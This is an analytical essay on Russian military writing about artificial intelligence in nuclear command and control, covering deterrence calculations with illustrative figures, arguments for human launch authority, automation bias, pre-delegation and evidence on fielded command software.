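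AI alone reduces the number of warheads needed by a factor of nine, but 180 for one launcher is still far too many to be practical. The attack becomes conceivable only with more satellites and with missiles based near Russia. All three numbers are too high because the launcher has to stay on passable ground, but a launcher hidden under trees may never appear in an image. These estimates give some support to two Russian worries. One is American intermediate-range weapons near Russia, which Protasov and his 2019 co-authors listed among the main threats. The other is a swarm that searches for its targets on arrival, which would not need an up-to-date image.

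AI adds little to the search for large command bunkers, which do not move and which foreign planners have had decades to find. It could help more in locating mobile command posts or breaking into computer networks. According to Shakirov, writers from the Rocket Forces and the Combined Arms Academy expect future wars to centre increasingly on a contest between the two sides' control systems, which would make those systems the main targets.

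A large force is unlikely to lose all its launchers, and with them its ability to retaliate, unless each one is almost certain to be destroyed. If each of the 100 launchers has a 90% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, ten survive on average with 40 warheads, and the chance of losing all 100 is about 0.003%. At 99%, one launcher survives on average, and the chance of losing them all is 37%. An American system could therefore get much better at finding launchers without coming close to disarming Russia.

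This calculation assumes that the launchers are lost independently. A stolen dispersal plan could expose many launchers at once, and a broken command link could leave all the survivors without orders. If orders travel over five channels and each has a 90% chance of being destroyed, there is a 59% chance that all five are lost. In this example the launchers are fairly safe but the communications are not, so the control systems are probably the right thing to worry about.

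The article's argument is weakest on matching the opponent. A deterrent force needs enough surviving weapons and a way to order their use, and neither depends on having the same technology as the enemy. If Russia could find every American submarine, its own launchers would be no harder to find, but the United States would be less confident that it could retaliate, and perhaps quicker to fire in a crisis. "Mirror measures" of this kind could make both countries less safe.

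Russian military thought also has a strong tradition of avoiding expensive arms races. Puranen and Kukkola identify the asymmetric response, which uses cheap and indirect means to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, as a recurring idea, although Russian authors seldom link it explicitly to AI. By that logic, deploying a few thousand inflatable decoy launchers might be a better way to counter a billion-dollar satellite network.

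The argument for matching rivals' AI is stronger when it covers the armed forces as a whole. Russia wants to win conventional wars too, and a country that neglects AI will find it harder to understand or deceive an opponent's AI. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian scholars acknowledge the risk of an AI arms race but think that falling behind would threaten Russia's security and sovereignty. These reasons support having military AI in general but give little guidance on where to use it, and nuclear command is a poor place to try to catch up with rivals.

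In practice, governments may not make this distinction. Saltini (2023), in *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, warns that hope of an advantage and fear of falling behind could push China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States into a race to integrate AI into exactly these systems. Such a race would have few restraints. An article in the Moscow journal *Russia in Global Affairs* points out that competition in new technologies is growing while the older arrangements for building confidence and reducing risks are collapsing.

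### Automating command or protecting it

The last step of the chain treats automation as the only remedy. Shanahan separates the functions of nuclear command from the means that carry them out. The functions include decision-making (assessment, review and consultation) and directing the forces once someone has decided. The means include communications and other equipment. A country can put a great deal of AI into the means without changing who makes the decision.

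Suppose retaliation requires the leadership to decide in time and the order to arrive. If the leadership decides in time in 80% of cases, and at least one copy of the order gets through the five fragile channels 41% of the time, retaliation follows in 0.8 × 0.41, or about 33% of cases. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways of raising this percentage.

| Measure | Leadership decides in time | Order arrives | Retaliation |
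| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 80% | 41% | 33% |
| Software speeds up analysis and staff work | 95% | 41% | 39% |
| Five more channels of the same quality | 80% | 65% | 52% |
| Same five channels, each now lost only 60% of the time | 80% | 92% | 74% |

Protecting the communication channels helps far more than speeding up the launch decision, because the channels were the weak part. AI could help protect them, for example by detecting intruders or routing messages around jamming, and would not be used to decide whether to launch.

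The result changes if the leadership is more likely to fail than the channels. Suppose the improved channels work 92% of the time, but an attack leaves the president enough time to decide in only 30% of cases. Retaliation then follows 28% of the time, and doubling that 30% to 60% would raise this to 55%. This is the best argument for automating command, and it gets stronger as warning times shrink. At its extreme, it supports delegating the launch decision to a machine in advance.

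A state can also make its leadership less vulnerable without speeding up its decisions, for example by moving leaders early or giving them more places to command from. These measures depend less on unproven software than AI does.

Some authors Shakirov quotes take a middle position that amounts to a case for decision support. They think improving decisions is becoming more urgent as wars speed up, and they want commanders to do this by using "the available automated systems". They also admit that the data these systems need are voluminous, varied and contradictory.

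Other authors in *Voennaya Mysl* would restore the certainty of retaliation by putting new technology into weapons. Massicot describes three versions of the idea:

- Protasov and his 2019 co-authors want non-nuclear strikes on American missile defences, especially those at sea, so that enough Russian warheads would get through later.
- Colonels Evsiukov and Khriapin (2020) want new weapons, including lasers, that could be used against satellites or missile defences for the same purpose.
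- Vokin and Makarov, the retired colonels who proposed "distance cybernetic weapons", suggest a winged carrier for warheads that would use AI to adapt its flight, making it harder to intercept.

None of these proposals requires more automation in nuclear command, and only the last depends on AI, but they still carry risks. If Russia destroyed missile-defence ships or blinded satellites before a nuclear war had begun, the Americans might think it was starting one. The third proposal seems the least provocative, because a manoeuvring warhead does nothing until Russia fires it. However, Vokin and Makarov also discuss software that recognises and chooses targets in flight, which would raise other problems on a nuclear weapon.

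So the argument gives Russia good reasons to protect its command links, and perhaps to use AI for that purpose, but it does not establish that Russia must automate command. An American observer might have trouble telling a new Russian program for routing orders from one for generating them, since the press could describe both as "AI in the combat control system".

### How rivals interpret each other

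A 2023 study by Anna Nadibaidze and Nicolò Miotto, which Puranen and Kukkola list among earlier research on Russian military AI, examines misreadings of this kind. Nadibaidze and Miotto analysed how American officials talked about military AI from 2014 to 2023, and how Russian officials did from 2017. In their view, AI's effect on strategic stability depends partly on its technical capabilities and partly on what policymakers believe about the technology and about other countries' intentions. They conclude that each side has portrayed the other's AI capabilities as a threat, amid distrust and competition.

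This fits the Russian articles fairly well. Few of the officers who write about American AI can have seen an American system, so they rely heavily on American announcements, budgets and press reports. American officials and companies have reasons to exaggerate what their AI can do, and Russian authors who want money for their own projects have reasons to believe them. The exaggeration could then get back to Americans through the Russian articles.

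But the launcher example gives 180 warheads or 11 depending on satellites and missile bases, whatever anyone in Moscow believes. A Russian planner who noticed that change would have a real reason to worry. Talks and shared definitions could correct an exaggerated fear of American software, but they would not move the missiles further away.

Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* adds that nuclear powers do not all reason about deterrence in the same way. It also questions whether human rationality can still ensure control and restraint in nuclear decisions as AI spreads through military strategy. The title presumably refers to Kenneth Waltz, who argued that nuclear weapons make states cautious.

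In the dispute over missile defence, American officials usually describe it as protection against a small attack by a country such as North Korea, while Russian authors consider what it could do after an American first strike, when few Russian warheads remain to be stopped. Tracking software can be interpreted in the same two ways. An American planner might want it to limit the damage in a war that Russia had started, while a Russian planner would see preparations for a disarming strike. Neither is irrational, and more accurate information about the software would not settle the matter, because they disagree about its purpose.

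In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, lists the dangers that recent studies emphasise, including machine miscalculation, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare, and ways around the human checks that slow escalation. He argues that states with less confidence in their second strike, meaning their ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, are more likely to integrate AI dangerously. He made much the same argument in 2019 with Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green.

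Worry about a disarming strike is common in Russian military journals, although most outside estimates suggest that the country has little reason to fear one. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and keeps missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines, so a successful strike would have to defeat all three. If a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate matters most, as Horowitz argues, this worry may be more important than the arsenal.

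The journals are an imperfect measure of confidence in Russia's deterrent. An author who thinks the deterrent is secure has little reason to write about it, and a research institute seldom wins funding by reporting that there is no problem. The commanders who would decide on automation may be less worried than journal authors, or they may know of weaknesses that open journals could not publish.

Soviet history partly supports Horowitz. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that American missiles based in Europe could destroy Moscow within minutes, and Soviet engineers built Perimeter. Low confidence did lead to more automation, but even then the Soviet Union apparently never deployed the fully automatic version.

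## Arguments for keeping the launch decision human

The Soviet Union apparently did not make launch fully automatic, and the officers who run Russia's missiles today say in public that they would not either. Their statements are brief, though, and they mostly do not explain what the person they want to keep in the process would do.

### Statements by commanders and officials

Igor Fazletdinov takes the firmest position. According to Shakirov's survey for the European Leadership Network, he holds that no level of artificial intelligence should remove people from the control loop of nuclear missile systems. The original article is hard to trace, so his post and his reasons are uncertain. Shakirov presents this view as one that Russian military scholars share. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, also describe a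 broad Russian consensus on a human-centred approach to nuclear use. But Shakirov's survey is one of the two studies they cite for it, so their account provides little independent confirmation.

The words "no level" make Fazletdinov's claim a matter of principle. That position would not change if AI came to make fewer mistakes than officers do, whereas an objection based only on AI's mistakes would have to be dropped. The term "control loop" is much vaguer. The loop runs from detecting an attack to firing a missile and reporting back, so one person anywhere along it would satisfy the wording.

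In Shakirov's account, Colonel General Sergey Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, says that the delivery of combat orders is automated but not automatic, and he rejects the idea that better AI will lead the force to give up its duty shifts. In Su and colleagues' translation of a December 2024 interview with the Defence Ministry's newspaper, *Krasnaya Zvezda*, he called replacing a human in the launch decision "currently impractical", because the AI that his force was introducing, even for some routine operations, had not been "fully studied and worked out". He added that nuclear weapons need "constant human attention" because of their "colossal power".

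The first of these arguments would no longer apply if engineers finished studying the technology, but the second does not depend on how good the software is. Karakayev was still in command in May 2026, when RIA Novosti reported his briefing to Putin on a test of the Sarmat missile, but he discussed the missile's power, not AI. No later statement of his on AI seems to have appeared by late 2026.

Other senior figures spoke about military AI during 2026, mostly without mentioning nuclear forces. In February Gazeta.ru reported an interview with Colonel General Vasily Trushin, a deputy chief of the General Staff who chairs the armed forces' military-scientific committee. He said that a person without technological support can no longer keep up the necessary speed of control. In June, according to the military television channel Zvezda, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov told new officers that a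 person always stands behind every algorithm and machine. Taken literally, his statement would also apply to a fully automatic launcher, because a person would have to build it and switch it on.

Putin came closest to the nuclear question at the Valdai discussion club on 1 October. Vesti.ru reported that he praised the Soviet officer who disbelieved a false missile warning in 1983, and argued that an algorithm would have treated the same data as grounds for a retaliatory strike. In November, Argumenty i Fakty reported another warning from him that AI can do harm, including in the military sphere. His view matters more than anyone else's because he would make the launch decision, but a speech does not bind him or his successor. A year before the speech, Su and colleagues had found that Russia still had no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces, and his remarks do not amount to one.

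### Four reasons and what each rules out

The risk of software error is the argument practitioners raise most readily. Anoshko made this point by referring to *Terminator*, and Karakayev's first argument is a version of it. Galkin and Stepanov wrote about the safety of AI in military systems in the April 2021 issue of *Voennaya Mysl*, the same issue in which Burenok warned against letting systems change their own algorithms. It is hard to find accounts of which failures Galkin and Stepanov had in mind, or which tests and safeguards they proposed.

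Nikolaev and Abramov work at a military university of radio electronics, one as an economist and the other as a teacher in the foreign languages department. They have developed a set of indicators for the risks of using AI in the analytical work of military headquarters, and a procedure for calculating them. Measuring the risk would be much harder for a launch decision than for staff work. Suppose the software must mistake no more than one false alarm in 10,000 for an attack. By the rule of thumb given earlier for missile tests, engineers would have to test it on 30,000 false alarms without a single mistake. If serious false alarms happen ten times a year, collecting that many would take 3,000 years. Simulated alarms are quick to produce, but they include only the causes that somebody thought of.

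This is a reason to keep the officer only until someone shows that software would be safer. People also make mistakes, as the designers of the Soviet warning satellites argued when they dropped the operator's visual channel.

**Hostile interference.** Stefanovich worries about attacks on decision-support tools and their data. Su and colleagues describe a slower method, corrupting the data on which a network trains. A good test record provides little reassurance against such interference, because an intruder can wait to cause a failure until it would do the most harm, whereas ordinary faults occur at random.

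The risk of false data rules out any unbroken electronic path from data that an enemy can influence to a missile launch. This risk extends beyond the launch decision, because false data can do damage much earlier, in a program that estimates the enemy's intentions. It may not always favor human control, since an isolated automatic system with its own sensors might be harder to deceive than an officer who reads a networked screen. The officer adds protection only if he has some information that the enemy has not tampered with.

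**Irreversibility.** An operational ballistic missile cannot be called back, which is presumably part of what Karakayev means by constant human attention. The effect on the decision is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *F* the harm from launching at a false alarm, and *M* the extra harm from holding fire during a real attack. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from launching and *pM* from waiting, so launching is the lesser harm only if

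*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the harm of launching on a false alarm (*F*) is 99 times the harm of not launching during a real attack (*M*), the leadership should be more than 99% sure that an attack is real before it launches. *M* is relatively small for a country whose surviving missiles can still fire later. If dispersing the missiles better halves *M*, the threshold rises to about 99.5%. The 50% chance of an attack indicated by the two sensors in the earlier example is far below both thresholds.

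Because a launch is irreversible, weak evidence cannot justify it, whether a person or a machine decides. A machine could apply the threshold as well as a person could, but it could not find *F* and *M* in any data, because they depend on how one weighs the deaths of one's own citizens against the deaths of others. Somebody would have to choose those values before the crisis.

A stricter version of the argument would require a person to approve every irreversible step and leave the reversible steps to machines. Software could then send launchers out of their garrisons without human approval. That step is reversible in principle, but the other side might respond to it with an irreversible one.

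Responsibility is the only one of the four arguments that would still apply to a perfect machine. In a 2021 article on military AI in *Izvestiya RARAN*, Burenok identified eight problems of complying with international humanitarian law. This law limits how states may fight, and enforcing it requires somebody who can answer for an attack. Su and colleagues cite an opinion in which the French defence ministry's ethics committee asks for clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever AI does within a system. Russian policy already names the president as the person who decides on nuclear use.

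The argument from responsibility rules out a launch for which nobody is accountable, but it sets very few requirements for how the accountable person decides. A president who approves a launch after ten seconds is as responsible as one who questions the evidence for ten minutes. A president who switches on an automatic system a week before the attack could also claim that the decision was his.

| Reason | What it rules out | What it would still allow |
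| --- | --- | --- |
| Software error | Software less reliable than the officer it replaces, or untested | Automatic launch, if tests could ever prove it safer |
| Hostile interference | An unbroken path from exposed data to a launch | An isolated automatic system |
| Irreversibility | Launch on weak evidence; on the strict version, any irreversible step without a person | Automatic alerts and dispersal |
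| Responsibility | A launch for which nobody answers | A leader who approves without checking, or who decides in advance |

The first three reasons alone cannot support a principle as strong as Fazletdinov's. Only the argument from responsibility, or the strict version of the argument from irreversibility, can justify the words "no level of artificial intelligence". Karakayev's word "currently" fits the argument from software error, and his remark about colossal power fits the argument from irreversibility.

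### Assessing, approving and passing on

All four reasons depend on what the person does, as Putin's example from 1983 illustrates. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the satellite warning centre outside Moscow when the system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. According to Nazir and Imtiaz in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the alert had the system's highest confidence level, and the protocol was to report it up the chain immediately. Petrov's formal task was therefore close to passing on a message, but he assessed the evidence and concluded that the alarm was false.

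Putin is surely right about that night's algorithm, since it had just raised the alarm. His point is less convincing as a general claim about algorithms. Five missiles are far too few for a disarming first strike, and a programmer could have written that into the software as a simple rule. An officer's advantage is that he can think of such a rule when he needs it, even if nobody has thought of it before. The incident is also only one case, remembered because Petrov was right, and an officer who disbelieved a real attack would have shown the same independence.

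There are at least three different tasks that a person in the process might have:

- He assesses the evidence, which means that he looks at the measurements, compares them with other information and reaches his own conclusion.
- He approves a machine's assessment. The software has reached a conclusion, and he accepts or rejects it.
- He passes on an order. He checks that it is genuine and carries it out or forwards it, without asking whether the attack is real.

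The next table uses invented numbers to show how much the officer's task matters. The software has already classified a thousand false alarms as real attacks. An officer who assesses every alarm recognises 90% of the false ones but rejects one real attack in twenty. The approving officer is equally skilled but assesses only one alarm in ten and accepts the rest.

| The officer's task | False alarms that get past him | Real attacks he wrongly rejects |
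| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing the evidence | 100 | 5% |
| Approving the machine's assessment | 910 | 0.5% |
| Passing on an order | 1,000 | None |

Russian terminology classes all three systems as automated rather than automatic. The assessing officer stops 900 of the false alarms, while the approving officer stops only 90. But the assessing officer makes retaliation less certain, so a commander who cares most about ensuring retaliation might prefer one of the other two systems.

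Karakayev's duty shifts mostly carry out launch orders, and the Space Forces run the warning system, so his promise to keep the shifts does not guarantee that anyone will judge the warning data. The shifts still offer some protection against a forged order. If an intruder sends a forged order to ten regiments on a quiet day, and each shift independently has a 20% chance of finding it strange enough to query, the chance that at least one will query it is 89%. The query helps only if word of it reaches the other regiments before they fire.

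Diplomats instead speak of a human "in the loop", which usually means that the system waits until a person acts, or "on the loop", which means that it continues unless a person stops it. Neither phrase distinguishes an officer who assesses from one who merely approves. A 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues summarise, more concretely lists abilities that operators should have, such as exercising judgement, limiting targets and the duration of use, changing the mission and switching the system off. The last two are of no use once a ballistic missile has been launched.

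Russia has resisted definitions of this kind. In the talks on autonomous weapons, it called discussion of "meaningful" control, or of forms and degrees of human involvement, inappropriate. In its submission to the UN on military AI, *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*, it nevertheless expressed interest in further discussion at specialised forums. Su and colleagues report that officials from some non-nuclear states, by contrast, fear that a principle of human control could legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that this concern led the United States to leave the principle out of a 2023 declaration on military AI.

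### When officers see only the machine's conclusions

Stefanovich's first challenge is that officers may stay in the process but form their views solely from machine data, which is the extreme form of automation bias. In terms of the three tasks, the officer gradually moves from assessing to approving, although his orders and job title stay the same.

An officer need not be lazy to stop checking a program's results. Suppose the program is right in 99 exercises out of 100 and checking each result takes two minutes. If his superiors grade him on speed, skipping the check helps him in 99 of those exercises and hurts him in one. An officer who takes part in 50 exercises a year would meet an error about once every two years, so he would reasonably learn that checking is a waste of time.

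The president and the chief of the General Staff do not read radar tracks themselves. They rely on the warning centre's judgement that the attack is real. If the officers at the centre have stopped assessing the evidence, having three people with nuclear briefcases does not help, because everybody above those officers is approving the machine's conclusion too, probably in the belief that specialists have checked it.

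If people can no longer keep up without technological support, as Trushin argues, they cannot check the technology without support either, which makes this problem harder to solve. A second program could help them, but only if it does not share the first one's errors.

Some remedies are fairly simple. Instructors could plant errors in one exercise out of ten, so that the same officer would meet five a year. The officer could also record his own estimate before the program shows him its answer. Both remedies take time, and the second is practical only when he has enough minutes to form an estimate, which is more likely with a distant land-based missile than with one fired from a nearby submarine.

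### Launch authority given to a machine in advance

Stefanovich's second challenge is that pre-delegation to machines may return to the agenda if strategic stability deteriorates quickly. This is a forecast, and he does not recommend pre-delegation. Authors who discuss pre-delegation usually cite the Perimeter retaliation system as the precedent.

Automating the launch decision would be very risky because computers malfunction, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. The essay explains that automation is nonetheless attractive because it makes a nuclear threat more credible. A leader may have good reasons not to carry out the threat, since the enemy could retaliate, and the enemy knows this. A computer would not take retaliation into account unless somebody programmed it to.

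The worse the political situation, the higher the risk of a mistaken launch a government might accept from an automatic system. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a grave crisis carries a 5% chance of an attack meant to kill the Russian leadership, and that an automatic system would deter the attacker enough to lower this to 1%. The system then reduces the risk of nuclear war if its chance of firing by mistake during the crisis is below about 4%. In a quiet year, the two chances of attack might be 0.01% and 0.002%, and the system would have to fire by mistake less than once in 12,500 years to be worth having. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

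Engineers would need years to build and test an automated launch system, so a government would have to start in peacetime, when the case for it is weakest. The system can deter only adversaries who know about it, but announcing it during a crisis might convince the other side that Russia was about to attack.

The strength of the argument from software error also depends on what the system has to detect. Stefanovich writes about automating a retaliatory strike. The argument is weaker against a system that waits for nuclear explosions on Russian territory, because these are much better evidence of an attack than radar tracks. The argument from responsibility still applies, but a president could say that he made the decision when he switched the system on. Karakayev's distinction may not exclude such a system either. Someone could call it automated because a person switched it on, even though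 no person would take part after the attack began.

Giving launch authority to surviving generals would also make retaliation more certain. A general can recognise that an explosion was an accident, or decide that retaliation no longer serves any purpose. A supporter of automation would object to the second possibility.

### Whether military authors have answered

No Russian military author appears to have answered Stefanovich's two challenges directly in the open literature. Karakayev has promised to keep the duty shifts, so officers will be present, but they may not judge the evidence for themselves. Nikolaev and Abramov come closer to answering the first challenge because they discuss the analytical work of headquarters, where reliance on machine conclusions would begin, but their indicators are for military command in general. On the second challenge, Karakayev's phrase "currently impractical"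 leaves open what he would recommend if the software improved or relations with the United States collapsed.

No Russian military author appears to argue openly for automatic nuclear launch. Russian military journals print proposals for anti-satellite lasers and self-learning command systems, so their editors do not avoid bold ideas, and the absence is some evidence that automatic launch has little support among officers who publish. It is weaker evidence about officers who do not publish, because a serving officer who called for automatic launch would be contradicting the commander of the Rocket Forces and proposing to take a decision away from the president, and any serious plan would be secret.

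## What the articles show about systems in service

A journal article is weak evidence that anyone has built the system it proposes. It can even be evidence that no one has, because secrecy leaves officers least free to write about a system once it is close to service.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 conceivable uses of AI in nuclear command, and that authors publish on some of them.

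| Status of the idea | Number of ideas | Share that gets an article | With an article | Without an article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody is working on it | 700 | 30% | 210 | 490 |
| Early research | 250 | 60% | 150 | 100 |
| In service | 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 |

Finding an article then raises the chance that someone is researching the idea from 25% to 41%, but lowers the chance that the system is in service from 5% to about 1%. The result depends heavily on the assumed 10% chance that an article would appear if the system were in service, which is a guess about how strict Russian secrecy is. That figure would be far too low for the guard robots, which the Defence Ministry likes to show off, so an article about them would be a sign that they exist.

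### A decade of military periodicals

Puranen and Kukkola's December 2025 study is useful mainly for its breadth. They searched more than ten years of Russian military and security periodicals in EastView's collection, along with leading foreign policy journals, and used leaders' statements, laws, planning documents and news reports for context. They marked the references to AI, grouped them into themes, and condensed these into seven "core assumptions" of Russian thinking about AI and war.

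Nuclear weapons come up mainly in the sixth assumption, which is that AI will change strategic stability and deterrence. Russian authors expect this to happen through AI's effects on nuclear command, early warning, missile defence, long-range conventional weapons and cyberwarfare. The study is good evidence that they expect this, but it doesn't distinguish between Russian AI used in a Russian command post and American AI used to help attack one. Puranen and Kukkola note that Russian scholars see AI more as a threat than as an opportunity, so many of them may be thinking of American AI. The study also doesn't count the articles behind each assumption, so readers can't tell whether an assumption rests on half a dozen texts or fifty.

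The Russian authors are fairly cautious about timing and expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years. They give AI a supporting role in command, while Chinese authors anticipate a "hybrid intelligence" of people and machines.

The war in Ukraine illustrates Puranen and Kukkola's warning that the debate does not match how the forces prepare. Some theorists had argued that technology-enhanced manipulation and deception might avert war altogether. Within a few years Russia was fighting a large conventional war, which Trushin, writing in 2025, called a "watershed war" that contradicts earlier theory. If the journals were a poor guide to that war, they may also be a poor guide to the next nuclear command system.

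Some ideas do get from research into policy, however. In her 2021 review, Fink credits Burenok with leading research more than a decade earlier on "strategic deterrence through the use of force", which means using precision strikes to manage escalation. The concept is now part of doctrine. An article by someone with his record deserves more weight than one by a cadet, even if both propose the same thing.

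### From an idea to a missile regiment

A proposal has to pass through several institutions before it reaches a regiment. In outline:

1. A Defence Ministry institute studies the idea and helps to draft the requirements.
2. A department of the ministry acts as the customer, which means that it orders the system, pays for the work and accepts the result.
3. The state armament programme sets priorities and reserves money.
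4. A company builds a prototype, and the ministry tests it.
5. The ministry adopts the system, factories produce it and units learn to use it.

The 46th Central Research Institute has reportedly been the Russian Defence Ministry's lead body for military AI since 2021, although official confirmation is hard to find. The institute analyses how to develop and buy future weapons, so its influence is probably greatest on requirements and priorities. By 2021 Burenok no longer headed the institute but still worked closely with it, according to Fink.

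In May 2021 TASS reported that the Defence Ministry would set up an AI department with its own budget by 1 December. It cited Mikhail Osyko, a member of the government's Military-Industrial Commission, who described practical application as "something that is missing today". The ministry did not announce the department until August 2022. C4ISRNET's *Russia military to develop weapons using artificial intelligence* (2022) quotes the department's stated purpose as intensifying the use of AI in creating weapons and equipment. Its chief, Vasily Yelistratov, said that feedback from the troops in Ukraine was already helping to make weapons "more efficient and smarter", according to TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022). Neither 2022 report mentions nuclear command.

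In June 2023 the department met representatives of more than thirty companies, institutes and military bodies. According to an IIS notice (2023), they discussed AI standards and the relevance of developing methods and software for a Russian "integrated intelligent decision support system" for commanding troops. Since they were still discussing whether to develop the methods, a finished system probably did not exist, at least in the part of the ministry that this department serves.

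The ministry has not published its 2022 concept for military AI, but Russia's 2025 submission to the United Nations gives the full title, which refers to the armed forces' work on developing and using "Weapons Systems with AI Technologies". Judging by the title, the concept would cover an armed robot at a missile site but might not cover software that plans fuel deliveries or assesses radar tracks, since such software is not obviously a weapons system.

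Sources disagree on which years the armament programme covers. Puranen and Kukkola write that in 2021 AI became a priority of the programme for 2027–2033. A Kremlin statement in TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025) gives 2027–2036, which is more likely to be right because these programmes run for ten years. In December 2025 the programme was ready for Putin's approval.

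The statement promises "wide use" of innovative technologies, including AI, and then lists the top priorities, beginning with the strategic nuclear forces. Together, the two sentences do not establish a plan for AI in the nuclear forces, because the list also includes space systems, air defence, communications, electronic warfare and drones, and Russia could give the nuclear forces priority simply by buying more missiles. The public record also contains no budget. *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (Defense News, August 2024) reported that a new ten-year plan, probably a draft of this one, had a dedicated section on AI, but officials gave no figure.

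In one of the more specific public claims about AI and missile attack, the same article says that an AI capability is in development for the S-500 air-defence system, "with threat assessment and damage prediction of a possible ballistic missile attack". The article cites no source, and the wording is close to what Stefanovich wrote about early warning in 2019, so the claim may not be independent. Even if it is accurate, an S-500 crew would use the assessment to aim interceptors, and it would have little bearing on advice to a president unless the system also passes its conclusions to the warning centre.

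### Command software in practice

Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report, published in February 2026, is the most detailed recent account of what Russian forces actually use. She read the military journals and followed more than 150 Telegram channels and groups where engineers and volunteers discuss the software they supply to the front.

Russia began in the early 2000s with standards for its automated control systems, covering architecture, hardware and software integration, and communication protocols. One of CSIS's sources is a 2025 *Voennaya Mysl* article by A.A. Protasov and colleagues, presumably the same Protasov who wrote about AI and deterrence. In 2013 the ministry adopted Astra Linux, which RusBITech had been developing since 2008, as the common operating system for automated command, replacing Microsoft Windows. Russian engineers can read and change its source code, which they could not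 do with Windows, and it runs on Russian Elbrus and Baikal processors. However, a flaw in a common operating system can affect every system that uses it.

Common foundations did not produce a working integrated system. CSIS blames the organisation of the work more than the technology. State institutes that are good at missiles and electronic warfare equipment lack the people and methods for modern software. Before designing a system, they survey its future users mostly with paper questionnaires, and the data often arrive late or incomplete. Responsibility for data is scattered, and the standards are partly out of date on cybersecurity.

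Pavel Luzin, in *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, written around 2021, found similar problems. Existing systems worked poorly together, and paperwork slowed the handling of classified information. The 27th Central Research Institute, the ministry's main institute for automated control systems, was advertising for a researcher in applied mathematics at 30,000 to 40,000 roubles a month, about $400 to $540.

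The Unified Tactical-Level Control System gives reason to be cautious about official announcements. Russian authorities presented it as a breakthrough in digital command. It was reportedly used in the Kavkaz 2016 exercises and reached production by 2018, but later reports from the field described unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and weak resistance to jamming. In August 2025 Defence Minister Belousov announced another tactical system, Svod, with trials in units due that autumn. CSIS cannot tell whether Svod is new or a reworking of older projects.

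The software that did spread, Glaz/Groza, had a different origin. It appeared in about 2023, and nobody has publicly identified its developer. It turns a drone operator's click on a target into coordinates and firing data for artillery, and cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. By August 2025 it was in fairly wide use, and military schools were teaching it. Outsiders can compare the journals with practice only in conventional war, and there the large architecture that the journals described remains unfinished, while Glaz/Groza is in service. RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence institute, draws a related contrast between flexible Russian tactics and rigid command at higher levels.

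In mid-2025 Belousov also ordered a single database of the losses that drones inflict on the enemy. It collects results from drone units, and the stored video includes each pilot's personal number, which makes it harder to invent successes. The records are used to train pilots and AI models.

Russian specialists rate their own progress on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, where 1 means basic research and 9 means proven in operation. They put image and signal recognition at 6 to 9, but text analysis at only 1 to 3. Headquarters software must be able to analyze text, since commanders spend over 55% of their planning time preparing documents, and no certified military tool of this kind is in use. This is consistent with the 2023 meeting, where an intelligent decision-support system was still under discussion.

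### Which findings carry over to nuclear command

Bondar's report is about conventional forces and does not discuss nuclear command. The last column below is therefore inference.

| Finding | Would it apply to nuclear command? |
| --- | --- |
| Standards and Astra Linux | Plausibly, since the fifth-generation combat control system is also supposed to use only Russian electronics. Launch equipment may run on simpler, purpose-built software. |
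| Late data and paper surveys | Partly. The same ministry runs the projects, but a launch system has fewer kinds of user and more stable tasks. |
| Volunteer software | Hardly. Volunteers have no access to the networks or the requirements. |
| Adapted foreign models such as Qwen and LLaMA | Probably not in combat control, because nobody can rule out hidden behaviour in a model trained abroad. Staff might use them for paperwork. |
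| Training data from drones | Very little, for the reason below. |
| Weak text analysis | Probably, for software that monitors politics or drafts plans. |

According to a Russian colonel cited by CSIS, Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day, mostly with drones. That is roughly 110,000 a year, and each could provide an example of what a target looks like and what happened to it. Nuclear command has no comparable supply of real examples. Progress in recognising tanks therefore shows that Russia has competent engineers and suitable tools, but it does not provide data about incoming warheads.

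Combat also exposes bad software. The tactical control system seemed reasonably successful in exercises and announcements until its faults emerged in the war. Outsiders know the nuclear combat control system almost entirely from exercises and announcements. It may be much better, since the state institutes have long experience with missiles and a launch order is far simpler than a live picture of a battlefield. But if it had similar faults, outsiders probably wouldn't have heard about them, and Russian commanders might not have either.

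Frontline units can benefit from a tool even if it fails one time in twenty. Sergei Smyslov, a Russian defence industry expert quoted by Defense News, expects AI to be used in fast systems "where errors are not so critical", such as missile defence, artillery shells and drones. By that standard, nuclear launch decisions should be among the last uses of AI, so its rapid adoption at the front is weak evidence that nuclear command will adopt it soon.

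### What secrecy and self-interest do to the record

Russia's law on state secrets covers military plans, the characteristics of weapons and much of the research behind them. Authors writing about nuclear command can still discuss general principles, foreign programmes and mathematical models, and most of the articles cover these subjects. Secrecy may also explain why the supply model's gains, as Shakirov reports them, are ratios such as 1.9 and 2.8, which an author can print without revealing how long a missile regiment takes to carry out its tasks. The researchers who ran the test on air conditioners may also have run other tests that they could not publish.

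Censorship allows some bad news to be published. In early 2025 Russian military scholars wrote that the ministry still had no full-scale system for managing drones and was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine. Comparable admissions about nuclear command are hard to find, and a reader of the journals cannot tell whether this is because the system works well or because nobody is allowed to say that it doesn't.

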